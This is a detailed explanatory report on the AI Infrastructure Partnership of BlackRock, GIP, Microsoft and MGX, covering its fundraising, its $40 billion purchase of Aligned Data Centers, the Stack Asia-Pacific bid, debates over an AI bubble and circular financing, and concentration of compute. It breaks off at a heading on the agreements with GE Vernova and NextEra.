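# The AI Infrastructure Partnership: the data-centre fund of BlackRock, Microsoft and Abu Dhabi's MGX

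## What the partnership is and who belongs to it

The AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP) is a fund that invests in data centres for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models, and in the electricity supply those centres need. Four organisations announced it in September 2024: the asset manager BlackRock, the infrastructure investor Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), Microsoft, and MGX, a state-backed technology investment company from Abu Dhabi. AIP aims to raise $30 billion from investors and to invest up to $100 billion in total, including borrowed money.

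AIP has completed one purchase so far. On 21 July 2026 it bought Aligned Data Centers, a Dallas company, together with MGX and GIP, in a deal that valued the business at about $40 billion. Dina (2026), in *Aligned Data Centers sold for $40bn in record deal*, described it as the biggest data-centre deal in history, while the parties called it only one of the largest private investments to date in digital infrastructure (Aligned Data Centers, 2026).

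Who owns data centres matters because AI depends on compute, the computing power used to train and run models. The chips that provide it cannot run without a building, cooling and a large power connection. A data centre's owner has a say in where to expand, which customers get space and on what terms. AIP's backers include a leading cloud company, the main supplier of AI chips and state investors from the Gulf and Singapore, so the fund's decisions affect competition and national security as well as investors' returns.

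### Funds, landlords and gigawatts

An infrastructure fund collects money from large investors, such as pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds), and spends it on long-lived assets like airports or power plants. The investors earn a return from the rents and charges on those assets, and from any profit when the fund sells them. A manager chooses and oversees the assets for a fee. Many funds also look for an anchor investor, whose large early commitment helps persuade others to invest.

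The money comes as equity or debt. Equity comes from the owners, who take the first losses and keep any remaining profit. Debt is borrowed and must be repaid with interest however the assets perform. At AIP's full targets, $30 billion of equity would support up to $70 billion of debt. If the fund bought $100 billion of assets on those terms and their value fell by 15 percent, AIP and its companies would still owe lenders $70 billion, so the owners' share would halve, from $30 billion to $15 billion. A 15 percent rise would lift the owners' share to $45 billion, before interest.

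Aligned is a data-centre developer. It finds land, secures power, builds the halls and the cooling, and rents the space to firms that install their own computers. Its customers include hyperscalers, neoclouds and ordinary large businesses, according to Aligned Data Centers' *AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock’s Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP)* (2025). Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

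The industry measures a data centre by the electrical power it can supply, since power limits how many chips a site can run. Large sites now reach a gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts. In an interview with BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, which BlackRock published, the interviewer Brian Sullivan equated one gigawatt with the power used by about 750,000 average homes. Aligned has 51 campuses and more than 6.4 GW of capacity, which by that measure equals the power used by about 4.8 million homes. The 6.4 GW figure includes both working and planned sites, and Aligned did not give the split when the sale closed.

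### The terms of September 2024

The founders launched the fund on 17 September 2024 under a longer name, the Global AI Infrastructure Investment Partnership (GAIIP). In the founding announcement, BlackRock (2024) and its partners said they would seek the $30 billion of equity "over time" from investors, asset owners and companies, but set no deadline. Reaching the $100 billion ceiling would depend on lenders. Most of the investment would go to the United States and the rest to "U.S. partner countries", which the founders did not list.

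They also promised an "open architecture", with full access "on a non-exclusive basis" for a range of partners and companies. This means the founders would not reserve the fund's data centres for themselves, and a rival of Microsoft could rent space or join. But the founders published no rule for dividing scarce capacity among customers and no commitment on price, so outsiders have little to check the promise against.

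Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the main reason for pooling money when he said that the spending needed for AI infrastructure and its energy supply "goes beyond what any single company or government can finance". Smith didn't estimate the total, but Fink described a multi-trillion-dollar investment opportunity in the same announcement. If the need is that large, the argument for outside capital is fair, but AIP would meet only a small part of the need even at its full $100 billion.

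Fink gave a different reason after the Aligned agreement in October 2025. He told the *Financial Times* that large technology companies could lease such data centres instead of building and financing them, EnterpriseAM reported. This would keep the buildings off the companies' balance sheets and help to preserve their high valuations, so even a company that can afford to build may prefer to rent. The argument is somewhat overstated, because US accounting rules require companies to record most long leases as liabilities once the lease begins.

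### What the founders bring

BlackRock gives the partnership access to investors on a scale few firms can match. It managed a record $14 trillion for clients at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). GIP contributes experience in owning and running physical assets, which include data centres, wind farms and airports, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, xAI join $30B AI investment consortium backed by Microsoft* (2025). GIP managed more than $200 billion by July 2026.

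GIP was still a separate company when the founders announced the fund. BlackRock completed its purchase of GIP two weeks later, on 1 October 2024, according to its annual filing for that year. It had agreed to pay $12.5 billion. That price is unrelated to the roughly $12.5 billion that AIP had raised from investors by January 2026 toward its $30 billion goal, according to PYMNTS's *BlackRock Says AI Partnership Raises $12.5 Billion Toward $30 Billion Goal*.

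Day-to-day control appears to lie with BlackRock and GIP. Fink chairs AIP, and Will Brilliant, who also heads digital infrastructure at GIP, is its chief executive, according to BlackRock's (2026) announcement of an agreement with the North American building trades unions. Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, the chief executive of MGX, is vice chairman. None of these three officers comes from Microsoft, although Data Center Dynamics once described the fund as operated by BlackRock and Microsoft. BlackRock also has a commercial reason to want the manager's role. 24/7 Wall St.'s *BlackRock's $68 billion private markets raise signals a fee model shift* (2026) pointed out that fees on private investments of this kind tend to be higher and last longer than fees on index funds.

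According to the founding announcement, Microsoft provides "funding as well as expertise". Microsoft is a hyperscaler, a type of company that rents from developers like Aligned. Through AIP, it can share in the rent its competitors pay.

MGX's main role is to provide money. Abu Dhabi created it in 2024 to invest in AI infrastructure, semiconductors and AI-enabled technology, and its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a member of the emirate's ruling family. MGX takes part in AIP's purchase of Aligned both as a founder of the fund and as a named buyer alongside it, so its stake in Aligned may be larger than its share of AIP alone would suggest. The same is true of GIP, which is also a named buyer.

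### Nvidia and xAI

On 19 March 2025 the founders shortened the name to AI Infrastructure Partnership and admitted Nvidia and xAI (BlackRock, 2025). Nvidia designs the chips that most AI developers use. xAI was Elon Musk's AI company, which made the Grok chatbot and competed with Microsoft in AI. The founders presented the two companies' joining as a sign of their commitment to open architecture. The energy companies GE Vernova and NextEra Energy agreed to collaborate with the fund at the same time.

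The founders also widened the geographical remit. AIP would still focus mainly on the United States, but its remit now covered members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy states, as well as US partner countries. Aligned's sites abroad show how broad this wording is. Mexico and Chile belong to the OECD, but Brazil, where Aligned has a site in São Paulo, was only a candidate for membership when AIP agreed to buy the company, so it presumably counts as a partner country.

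It is unknown how much the two newcomers, Nvidia and xAI, invested, if anything. Data Center Dynamics noted in March 2025 that the terms of any investment by the two were undisclosed, and Capital Brief said the same of the commitments of AIP's members in general. The partners also described the two companies' roles differently. Cisco (2025), a maker of network equipment that joined as a technology partner in May, counted both among the six organisations leading AIP. Three weeks later BlackRock (2025) and the other founders grouped both with Cisco as technology partners, though by October Nvidia had become a founder.

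| Date | Source | Nvidia's role | xAI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2024 | BlackRock | Supporter offering expertise | None |
| 19 March 2025 | BlackRock | New member, still technical adviser | New member |
| 13 May 2025 | Cisco | One of six leaders | One of six leaders |
| 3 June 2025 | BlackRock | Technology partner | Technology partner |
| 15 October 2025 | Aligned Data Centers | Founder | Later addition |
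| 21 July 2026 | Aligned Data Centers | No mention | No mention |

The October wording, in which Nvidia established the fund in September 2024 with the other four, is hard to reconcile with the earlier record. The original announcement gave Nvidia a supporting role, and the June 2025 list of founders omitted it. The new version soon appeared in news coverage. On the day of the Aligned agreement, Goldman (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that Nvidia was among the companies that formed the coalition in 2024. Nvidia may have later committed money on the same terms as the founders and been named a founder as a result, but AIP has not explained the change.

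Nvidia's accounts do not show whether it has invested in AIP. In its filing for the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported $3.3 billion of investments in "infrastructure financiers" under the equity method, which applies to holdings that give an investor significant influence but not control. The note on these investments does not name the financiers, so they may or may not include AIP. Nvidia could also hold a stake in AIP under another heading.

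xAI's standing moved the other way. The law firm Ropes & Gray, which advised one of AIP's later investors, listed Nvidia as a founder and xAI only as a source of "additional backing". PYMNTS still counted xAI as a member in January 2026. Then, on 2 February, SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced that it was acquiring xAI, as Tamsut (2026), in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*, reported. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, gave the value of the deal. SpaceX later retired the xAI brand and renamed the business SpaceXAI, according to *xAI Becomes SpaceXAI as Musk Completes the Rebrand*.

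It is unclear whether the renamed business still belongs to AIP. The buyer of a whole company normally takes over its existing investments, so SpaceX has probably inherited any stake xAI held. AIP's descriptions of itself in July and August 2026 list no members and omit Microsoft from the account of who set up the fund, so the absence of xAI from them is not evidence that it left.

### Kuwait, Temasek and the initial closing

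The next members to join contributed capital but no technology. On 3 June 2025 the founders announced that the Kuwait Investment Authority, Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund, had become AIP's first non-founder financial anchor investor. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, followed within days. BlackRock named it in slides for an investor day on 12 June, as The Straits Times' *Temasek Joins Group to Develop AI-Related Projects* (2025) reported. Raj Rao, GIP's president, announced its entry at the event, according to Asia Asset Management's *Singapore’s Temasek, Kuwait wealth fund join AI infrastructure investment group* (2025).

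AIP held its initial closing in October 2025, according to Ropes & Gray. At an initial closing, a fund accepts its first investors on binding terms, and it can then normally start investing while it continues to raise money. The agreement to buy Aligned came the same month.

Kuwait may also have an interest in Aligned separate from its commitment to the fund. The law firm Milbank (2026) advised Wren House, the Kuwait Investment Authority's arm for direct infrastructure investment, on the Aligned purchase, but did not give the form or size of any such interest.

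### What the members have not disclosed

A private fund has no general duty to publish its agreements with investors, and AIP has not done so. BlackRock reports the money raised as a single sum "from partnership founders and clients", without separating the two groups or giving a figure for any member. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much Microsoft has committed or which state investor has put in the most.

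Voting rights are equally unclear. Fink's and Al Idrissi's titles indicate that BlackRock and MGX have senior positions, but not who can approve or block a purchase or remove the manager. Large investors in private funds often negotiate such rights in confidential side agreements. AIP has also not disclosed its fees, or whether the founders and anchor investors pay less than other clients. This lack of disclosure matters most for the promise of open access. If Microsoft or Nvidia had a vote on which tenants Aligned accepts, non-exclusive access would be worth much less to their competitors. The public documents neither establish such a right nor rule it out.

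## How the fund raises money and what it has bought

### From commitment to rent

An investor in a fund like AIP normally signs a commitment, a binding promise to pay up to a fixed sum, and the manager calls for the cash after finding something to buy. The manager borrows the rest of the price, usually through a company that owns the asset, so lenders have a claim on the buildings and their rents but not on the investors' other wealth. Infrastructure funds generally work this way, but AIP has not published its own terms.

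Once the fund owns data centres, their tenants pay it rent. The rent first covers running costs such as staff, repairs and property tax, then interest and loan repayments. The owners keep what is left or spend it on new data halls.

If AIP meets its full targets, it would borrow $2.33 for every dollar of equity. Borrowing this much makes the owners' returns depend on interest rates as well as rents. Suppose a fund buys a data centre for $1 billion, using $300 million of equity and $700 million of debt, and the building earns $60 million a year after running costs. At 5 percent interest, lenders receive $35 million and the owners keep $25 million, a return of 8.3 percent on their equity. Without debt, they would have earned 6 percent.

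If interest rates rise and buyers of data centres want a return of 7 percent instead of 6, they will pay only $857 million for the same $60 million of income. The building loses 14 percent of its value, but the owners' share drops by 48 percent, from $300 million to $157 million, even though no tenant has left or missed a payment.

### How much AIP has raised

AIP had raised $12.5 billion by January 2026, which is 42 percent of its $30 billion target and would support about $42 billion of investment at the target ratio of debt to equity. Fink gave the $12.5 billion figure on an earnings call, where he also said that GIP's latest main fund had closed above its $25 billion target in July 2025, according to AlphaStreet's *BlackRock, Inc (BLK) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). AIP is therefore seeking more money for AI infrastructure alone than GIP sought for a general infrastructure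 fund.

BlackRock does not appear to have given a later total. Its August 2026 announcement of an agreement with the building trades unions repeated the $30 billion aim but did not give the amount raised. 24/7 Wall St. quoted Fink as saying in October that BlackRock had raised $68 billion in private markets over twelve months and that AIP had made its "first deployment this quarter". The $68 billion covers all of BlackRock's private funds, so it does not show whether AIP has gained any new investors. Fundraising may have slowed, or BlackRock may be waiting for a round number to announce.

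### The purchase of Aligned

Macquarie Asset Management, part of an Australian financial group, had owned Aligned since 2018, when, according to Dina, the company ran two sites with 85 megawatts (MW) of capacity. In October 2025 Macquarie's funds and their co-investors agreed to sell all of Aligned's equity. Kirkland & Ellis, a law firm that advised the buyers, said in its notice *Kirkland Represents AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock’s Global Infrastructure Partners* that the parties expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2026, subject to regulatory approvals.

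The sale closed on 21 July 2026, three weeks after that target. On 15 July, Fink told analysts that he expected it to close "in the coming weeks", according to *$BLK BlackRock Q2 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). The closing announcement did not explain the delay. Aligned kept its chief executive, Andrew Schaap, and its Dallas headquarters, and the buyers committed a further $5 billion to expand the company.

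| Date | Campuses | Capacity | Enterprise value | Value per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | 85 MW, running | Not known | Not known |
| October 2025 | 50 | Over 5 GW, running and planned | About $40 billion | About $8 billion |
| July 2026 | 51 | Over 6.4 GW, running and planned | About $40 billion | About $6.25 billion |

The $40 billion is Aligned's enterprise value, not the cash that AIP paid. Enterprise value is the price of a company's equity plus its net debt, which is its borrowings minus its cash. A buyer takes on the debt and pays the sellers only for the equity, so if Aligned had $15 billion of net debt, its equity would have cost $25 billion.

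The buyers have not disclosed how much debt Aligned Data Centers has or the price of its equity. Aligned has announced one securitization, a sale of bonds repaid from the income of a group of assets, for $1.18 billion. That is about 3 percent of its enterprise value, and a developer that has grown this fast probably owes much more.

AIP also split the $40 billion price with MGX and GIP, and the three have not said how they divided the equity or who will provide the further $5 billion. If equity covered 30 percent of the price, in line with AIP's overall targets, the three needed $12 billion between them. On that assumption, AIP should have money left for other purchases, because it alone had raised slightly more than $12 billion by January. It might not if equity covered more of the price or the other two buyers contributed little.

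### Why the price per gigawatt misleads

Between the agreement and the closing, the price per gigawatt appeared to fall by 22 percent, though the value of the business stayed the same, because Aligned reported more capacity. Its total includes planned sites as well as working ones. A planned gigawatt may be little more than land, permits and a utility's agreement to supply power, and it is worth much less than a finished one because the owner still has to pay for construction. The apparent 75-fold growth since 2018 is also misleading, because it compares 85 MW of running capacity with a total that includes plans.

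Meta, the owner of Facebook, and BlackRock expect to spend about $14 billion developing a 1 GW campus in El Paso, Texas, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta, BlackRock partner on US$14 billion El Paso data centre* (2026). If that is a rough guide to construction costs, $40 billion would build less than 3 GW. The buyers acquired Aligned's 6.4 GW for the same amount, so a large part of that capacity is probably still to be built.

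At El Paso's cost per gigawatt, the extra $5 billion would pay for a little over a third of a gigawatt without borrowing, or about 1.2 GW with debt at AIP's target ratio. Costs vary between sites, but Aligned will clearly need much more capital, most of it probably debt, to build what it has planned.

### The bid for Stack's Asia-Pacific sites

AIP's next purchase may be outside the Americas. On 24 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that a group including AIP and IFM Investors, an Australian manager of pension money, was in exclusive talks to buy Stack Infrastructure's Asia-Pacific data centres. The sites are in Tokyo, Osaka, Melbourne, Sydney and Johor Bahru in Malaysia. The price could reach $25 billion, according to The Star's *BlackRock, IFM close in on $25 billion Stack data center deal* (2026). *传贝莱德(BLK.US)与IFM接近敲定250亿美元收购Stack亚太数据中心* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, put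 the range at $20–25 billion. Stack's owner, the US investment firm Blue Owl, had first sought more than $30 billion.

In exclusive talks, a seller agrees to negotiate with one bidder for a time while that bidder examines the contracts and accounts. Either side can still withdraw. Four days after the Bloomberg story, Warner (2026) reported in *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific* that MGX was also looking for data centres in the region. The report may refer to the same bid or to a separate plan.

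By late November the bidders were considering a lower offer because the data-centre market had become more volatile, according to 황 (2026), in *[미국 특징주] 블랙록, 스택 인프라 아·태 데이터센터 인수가 낮추나*, a Korean account of a Bloomberg story of 25 November. The cut would apparently apply to the equity part of the offer. All these details about the talks come from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, so the several reports amount to one piece of evidence. The parties do not seem to have signed an agreement by early December.

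If the bidders paid $20–25 billion and funded 30 percent of it with equity, they would need $6–7.5 billion in equity between them. AIP could probably afford its part from the money it had raised by January, depending on how much it spent on Aligned.

### Whether AIP is in the El Paso venture

The El Paso campus could be mistaken for an AIP investment because it closely resembles AIP's business. Meta and BlackRock announced the venture on 28 July 2026, a week after the Aligned purchase closed. BNN Bloomberg reported Meta as saying that "BlackRock-managed funds" would own 80 percent and Meta would keep 20 percent. BlackRock is contributing about $4.9 billion in cash, and $12.5 billion of debt will finance part of its investment. AIP had raised the same amount in equity by January, but this is a coincidence.

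AIP probably has no money in the venture, though BlackRock has not named the funds that invested. Nothing public shows that AIP took part, and BlackRock also invests in data centres outside AIP. In November 2025, for example, its GIP unit formed a €2 billion data-centre venture with the Spanish construction group ACS, according to w.media's *BlackRock and Microsoft’s tech consortium raises US$12.5 billion for AI infrastructure development* (2026). Fink's October remark also fits an investment by other funds. He spoke of one AIP deployment, its first, in the quarter that included both deals, and the parties had already described Aligned as AIP's first investment.

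### The bubble criticism

Some recent warnings about AI investment come from people who profit from it. *黑石AirTrunk推迟15亿美元REIT IPO*, an article by 杨 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that Hock Tan, chief executive of the AI chip designer Broadcom, said in October 2026 that a lack of financing could replace component shortages as the industry's main constraint. The site also reported that Tan had compared many AI investors to gamblers in a casino.

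Firmus, an Australian data-centre company backed by Nvidia, sought a stock-market valuation of about A$43.7 billion. Jun Bei Liu of the Australian fund manager Ten Cap thought it should be worth less than A$10 billion, and Firmus withdrew its share sale on 8 October. Tan's and Liu's warnings concern the market in which AIP invests, though neither was talking about AIP, and Aligned is a much more established business than Firmus. AIP had agreed the price of Aligned a year earlier, when investors were more confident.

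Fink is far more optimistic. In October 2026 he said the market for compute could follow the growth of mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds that pay investors from a pool of home loans, according to *BlackRock Sees ‘Large Opportunity’ in Developing Compute Market* (Basar, 2026). These bonds turned mortgages into something pension funds and insurers could buy in bulk, and Fink sees a similar opening for BlackRock in computing power. The comparison also points to a danger, because losses on such bonds helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Many investors had relied on a bond's name and rating without checking whether the borrowers could pay.

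### The circular-financing criticism

Circular financing is an arrangement in which a supplier's money helps pay for purchases of its own products, which can make sales look stronger than the demand behind them. In late 2025, Jim Chanos and Michael Burry, two investors known for betting against companies they consider overvalued, criticised Nvidia on these grounds over its dealings with customers who buy its chips.

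If Nvidia has put money into AIP, a version of the loop could run through the fund. AIP would use that money to help Aligned build a data hall. A neocloud would rent the hall and fill it with Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could invest part of the proceeds in more data centres. Nvidia's role in finance is also growing. In 2026 it launched a $500 billion capital initiative, which *NVIDIA Pushes the AI Factory From Rack to Asset Class* (Vincent, 2026) describes as part of an extension of its strategy beyond hardware.

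Investing through AIP ties a chipmaker's money to its own sales much less closely than financing a customer directly. Suppose Nvidia invests $1 billion in a neocloud, which spends all of it on Nvidia chips. Nvidia records $1 billion of sales that its own money paid for, and if the neocloud fails, Nvidia loses both its investment and a customer. If Nvidia puts the same money into AIP instead, it pays for buildings and power connections. The tenant must find other money for its chips, and if it fails, Aligned can offer the data hall to another tenant.

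Buying an existing company also creates little new demand for chips. The payment for Aligned's equity went to Macquarie's funds and their co-investors, and only the additional $5 billion is meant for expansion. The circular-financing criticism of AIP is therefore fairly weak. A related and more serious risk is that a fall in demand for AI would reduce Nvidia's chip sales and AIP's rents at the same time, so an investment in AIP would give Nvidia little protection against a downturn in its own business.

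### The replies, and the market of autumn 2026

Defenders of data-centre investment usually reply that tenants sign long leases, that many of these tenants are among the world's most creditworthy companies, and that sites with a power connection are scarce. Fink added on the July call that hyperscalers need partners who can supply very large amounts of capital. BlackRock earns fees from supplying that capital, so he has an interest in making this argument, but there is evidence for it.

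In November 2026, Blackstone's data-centre trust and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, formed a $5 billion venture that covers 13 properties. Amazon will lease them back on a "triple-net" basis, which means it will pay the property tax, insurance and maintenance as well as the rent (Pascus, 2026, *Blackstone, Amazon Web Services Sign $5B Data Center Deal*). So investors were still willing to pay for a strong tenant on a secure lease in a weak market.

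AirTrunk, another Blackstone business, fared worse a month earlier. It planned to raise about $1.5 billion in Singapore by listing a trust that would own finished data centres with hyperscalers as tenants. It considered raising the trust's yield, the yearly payout as a share of the price, from 5.5 percent to about 6 percent, but demand was still too low, and AirTrunk postponed the listing to 2027. Ten-year US government bonds paid 5.22 percent at the time, as 杨 pointed out, so investors would have earned less than one percentage point extra for the risks of a single industry. Creditworthy tenants are unlikely to miss rent, but a fixed rent is still worth less when safe bonds pay more.

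Higher rates also weaken the case for borrowing. Fink said in July that insurers could earn 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points more than government bonds pay by lending through private markets. At October's bond yield, that implies loan rates of roughly 6.7 to 8.7 percent. For the $1 billion building described earlier, interest at 6.7 percent would take $47 million of the $60 million income and leave the owners a return of about 4.4 percent, less than the government bond pays. At 8.7 percent, interest would take all of the income. Developers often earn more on buildings they construct than on buildings they buy, so Aligned may do better. Any debt it took on earlier at fixed rates will also stay cheap until it falls due, but the planned sites need new loans.

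Aligned's rental income depends on its tenants' ability to pay. Its customers include neoclouds and ordinary businesses as well as hyperscalers, and it does not appear to have published each group's share of rent or the length of their leases. The mix matters because lenders had become wary of some cloud companies by October. 杨 reported that the extra interest investors demanded on unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, a large neocloud, had passed 10 percentage points for the first time. The unsecured bonds of Oracle, a much larger company, were trading like those of a borrower at serious risk of default. If companies like these pay much of Aligned's rent, long leases protect its income less than their length suggests.

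The scarcity of sites is the best supported of the three replies, though it has limits too. Goldman Sachs expects Australia and New Zealand to have a 0.7 GW shortage of data-centre capacity by 2030, but it considers financing the real constraint there. Scarcity mainly protects sites that already have power and tenants, and it helps planned sites only if their owners can afford to build. It also hasn't kept prices up in the Stack talks, where AIP's group was already bidding well below what Blue Owl first wanted. Lower prices would help AIP as a buyer but reduce Aligned's value.

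## What its data centres mean for control of computing power, electricity and water

### The layers of AI computing

AI computing has five layers: land with a power connection, the building, the chips, the cloud service that rents out the chips, and the AI model. AIP owns the first two through Aligned. Tenants and their customers supply the rest.

Aligned paid for its DFW-04 building in Plano, Texas, at an estimated cost of $161 million, according to a filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. The tenant is paying for a separate $120 million project to fit out a data hall inside it, according to a second filing. Aligned Data Centers' *Aligned and Lambda Partner to Power Next-Generation AI Infrastructure* (2025) announced that Lambda, a neocloud, had agreed to occupy the building.

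| Layer | Who provides it at DFW-04 | AIP members and partners in this business |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power connection | Aligned | GIP, Microsoft |
| Building | Aligned | GIP, Microsoft |
| Chips | Lambda, presumably | Nvidia as designer, Microsoft as owner |
| Cloud service | Lambda | Microsoft |
| AI model | Lambda's customers | Microsoft, xAI |

A landlord has much less freedom once a tenant has signed a lease. At QTS, a rival developer backed by Blackstone, the initial leases on one group of buildings run for 15 to 20 years, according to the rating agency KBRA (2026). Many leases also let the tenant renew, which S&P Global (2024) described as protection against large rent increases. Aligned has not published its leases.

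A landlord does not normally choose which models a tenant trains, and owning the building does not let it read the tenant's data. It can see how much power and cooling the tenant uses. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) reports that Aligned is installing Phaidra software that reads data from its building and electrical systems but cannot control them. Such data can show how hard the computers are working, but not what they are working on. A landlord could in theory cut off a tenant's power, but this would breach most leases and frighten other customers. It has the most leverage when a tenant wants more space or the tenant's lease runs out.

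### How large Aligned is

The scale of Aligned's 6.4 GW is hard to judge because the figure includes planned sites, and BTW Media pointed out after the sale that the new owners had disclosed no increase in working capacity. Aligned calls the total "operational and planned" capacity in the closing announcement but "committed power capacity" in *Hyperscale Campuses & Build-to-Scale*.

Aligned Data Centers says it is building a 540 MW campus in northwest Texas called Project Caprock. Its campus in Frederick, Maryland, could reach 264 MW, but the company was still constructing a 72 MW building there before the sale closed, according to CommercialSearch's *Aligned Taps $2.6B Credit Facility for Data Center Expansion*. At full size, the two campuses would make up about an eighth of the 6.4 GW.

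For comparison, data centres in the Americas had 43.4 GW of working capacity in mid-2026, 93.6 percent of it in the United States (Data Centre Magazine, 2026). The research group Epoch AI estimated in November that the largest AI site it tracks, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 MW in use (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026).

| Sites | Capacity | What the figure counts |
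|---|---|---|
| Aligned, 51 campuses | 6.4 GW | Working and planned |
| All data centres in the Americas | 43.4 GW | Working |
| All data centres in the Americas | 25.3 GW | Under construction |
| 99 large AI sites tracked by Epoch AI | 15.7 GW | Power for computers only |
| New Carlisle | 1.04 GW | Working, power for computers only |

Aligned's 6.4 GW would equal about 15 percent of working capacity in the Americas if all of it were running, so its true share must be smaller. The comparison with AI sites is less precise because cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent to the power that Epoch AI counts, and Epoch AI's estimates of capacity from cooling equipment can be wrong by up to a factor of two, according to TechSpot.

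Aligned's campuses average about 125 MW, even with planned capacity included. That is an eighth of New Carlisle's capacity, so AIP has bought many medium-sized sites, whereas the largest AI models tend to need very large ones. Caprock would be an exception, though Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

AIP looks even smaller next to the hyperscalers' budgets. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were on course to spend $600–700 billion in 2026. AIP's full $100 billion, which it would spend over several years, equals about 14 to 17 percent of their 2026 spending, and the $5 billion for expanding Aligned equals less than 1 percent.

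### Microsoft's own build-out

Microsoft has far more computing power outside AIP than it could get through the fund. Its two Fairwater campuses, near Atlanta and in Wisconsin, were together using about 1 GW in November 2026, and Microsoft plans to expand them to about 3.6 GW, according to Epoch AI figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026). Most of the increase is planned for the Wisconsin campus, which would go from 369 MW to 2,715 MW by 2028. OpenAI is a likely user of both campuses.

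Microsoft held chips equal in computing power to just under 3.5 million Nvidia H100s, which researchers use as a common measure. This put it second to Google, according to longform.social's account of Epoch AI's data.

Microsoft also rents data-centre space from the developer CloudHQ, according to GlobalCapital's *CloudHQ's $1.4bn data center ABS is first triple-A from two major agencies* (2026). It has ordered access to tens of thousands of chips from Lambda in a multi-billion-dollar deal, according to Sacra's *No side quests for Lambda*.

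Microsoft is not publicly known to rent from Aligned. The customers quoted on Aligned's home page, *Powering What's Next, Protecting What Matters*, are Oracle, Lambda and the software company Nutanix. Microsoft might use the Plano building indirectly, through Lambda. But Lambda has other sites, including one in Kansas City, and SiliconANGLE (2025) said only that some of the capacity Lambda was building might go to Microsoft.

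### The case that AIP concentrates computing power

Critics of concentration can point to AIP's membership, which includes Nvidia, Microsoft and perhaps still xAI. As part-owners of Aligned, these companies might learn early of a rival's plans to expand. If they had a say in leasing, they could also favour their own businesses or partners when data-centre space ran short.

Data-centre space is already short. Customers had reserved 88.9 percent of the capacity under construction in the Americas, according to Data Centre Magazine, so an AI company that has not reserved space may have few alternatives to a landlord like Aligned.

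Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. If Microsoft also gained influence over independent data-centre landlords, its rivals would have fewer data centres to rent outside its influence.

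Most investors cannot afford to build an AI data centre on their own, so smaller ones usually depend on a manager like BlackRock. An AI data centre typically costs $29 billion per gigawatt, according to Epoch AI (2025). That is about twice the cost of Meta and BlackRock's El Paso campus, but Epoch AI's figure probably includes the computers.

Lenders also give a developer a reason to prefer Oracle to a young AI company, even if the developer's owners never ask it to. Rating agencies treat a tenant's credit as the most important influence on the rating of a data-centre bond, according to Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), and a better rating makes borrowing cheaper. At the four campuses behind Aligned's July 2026 bond sale, large companies with investment-grade credit pay over 90 percent of the rent, according to Aligned Data Centers (2026). Small AI companies will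 often have to rent chips from these tenants instead of leasing a hall themselves.

### The case against

AIP promised non-exclusive access from the start, and there is no public sign that it has broken that promise. Those four campuses have 14 customers, so no single tenant has taken all the space. Aligned also rents to Lambda, which gives AI developers an alternative to the largest cloud companies. In the closing announcement, the buyers promised that Aligned would keep its "operational independence", but they did not define the term.

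Owners also have a strong commercial reason to serve rivals. Anthropic uses Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), according to the list on AIAIAI.FYI. SpaceXAI rents out capacity there although it competes with Anthropic in AI models. The arrangement might not survive a severe shortage, when SpaceXAI would have more reason to keep the capacity for itself.

Other funds are building data centres too. Blackstone said it would put $5 billion into a venture offering 500 MW of Google's AI chips, according to Campbell's *Inside Blackstone’s Bid to Rule Over AI Financing*. KBRA reported that Blackstone is also building a 974 MW campus in Michigan with the developer Related Digital, and that Oracle has leased all of it. But the rival groups have some ties. Blackstone's credit business lent Aligned an initial $600 million for a campus near Salt Lake City in 2024, and BlackRock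 is helping Meta, a competitor of Microsoft, build in El Paso.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading AI developers together probably used less than half. Their share may grow a lot within a few years.

AIP's direct effect on concentration is probably small for now, because its share of capacity is modest and its only purchase was an existing company. The preference for creditworthy tenants has a stronger effect, but it affects every developer that borrows heavily.

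Much of the dispute depends on who Aligned's tenants are, whether any AIP member has priority over space, and what the leases say about renewal and expansion. The public has the names of three customers and the summary of 14 unnamed tenants at four campuses, but not the leases or any rules on priority.

Concentrated ownership of computing power also affects how well governments can regulate AI. Companies owned about 40 percent of the computing power in leading AI supercomputers in 2019 and 80 percent in 2025, according to an Epoch AI study quoted by Human Progress. As the share held by universities and governments shrinks, fewer outsiders can build or test large models themselves, and officials depend more on what companies tell them. A small number of owners is easier to inspect, but they would also have more bargaining power against a regulator. The regulator could ask landlords for power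 records to check whether a site was as large or as busy as its operator reported.

### The agreements with GE Vernova and NextEra

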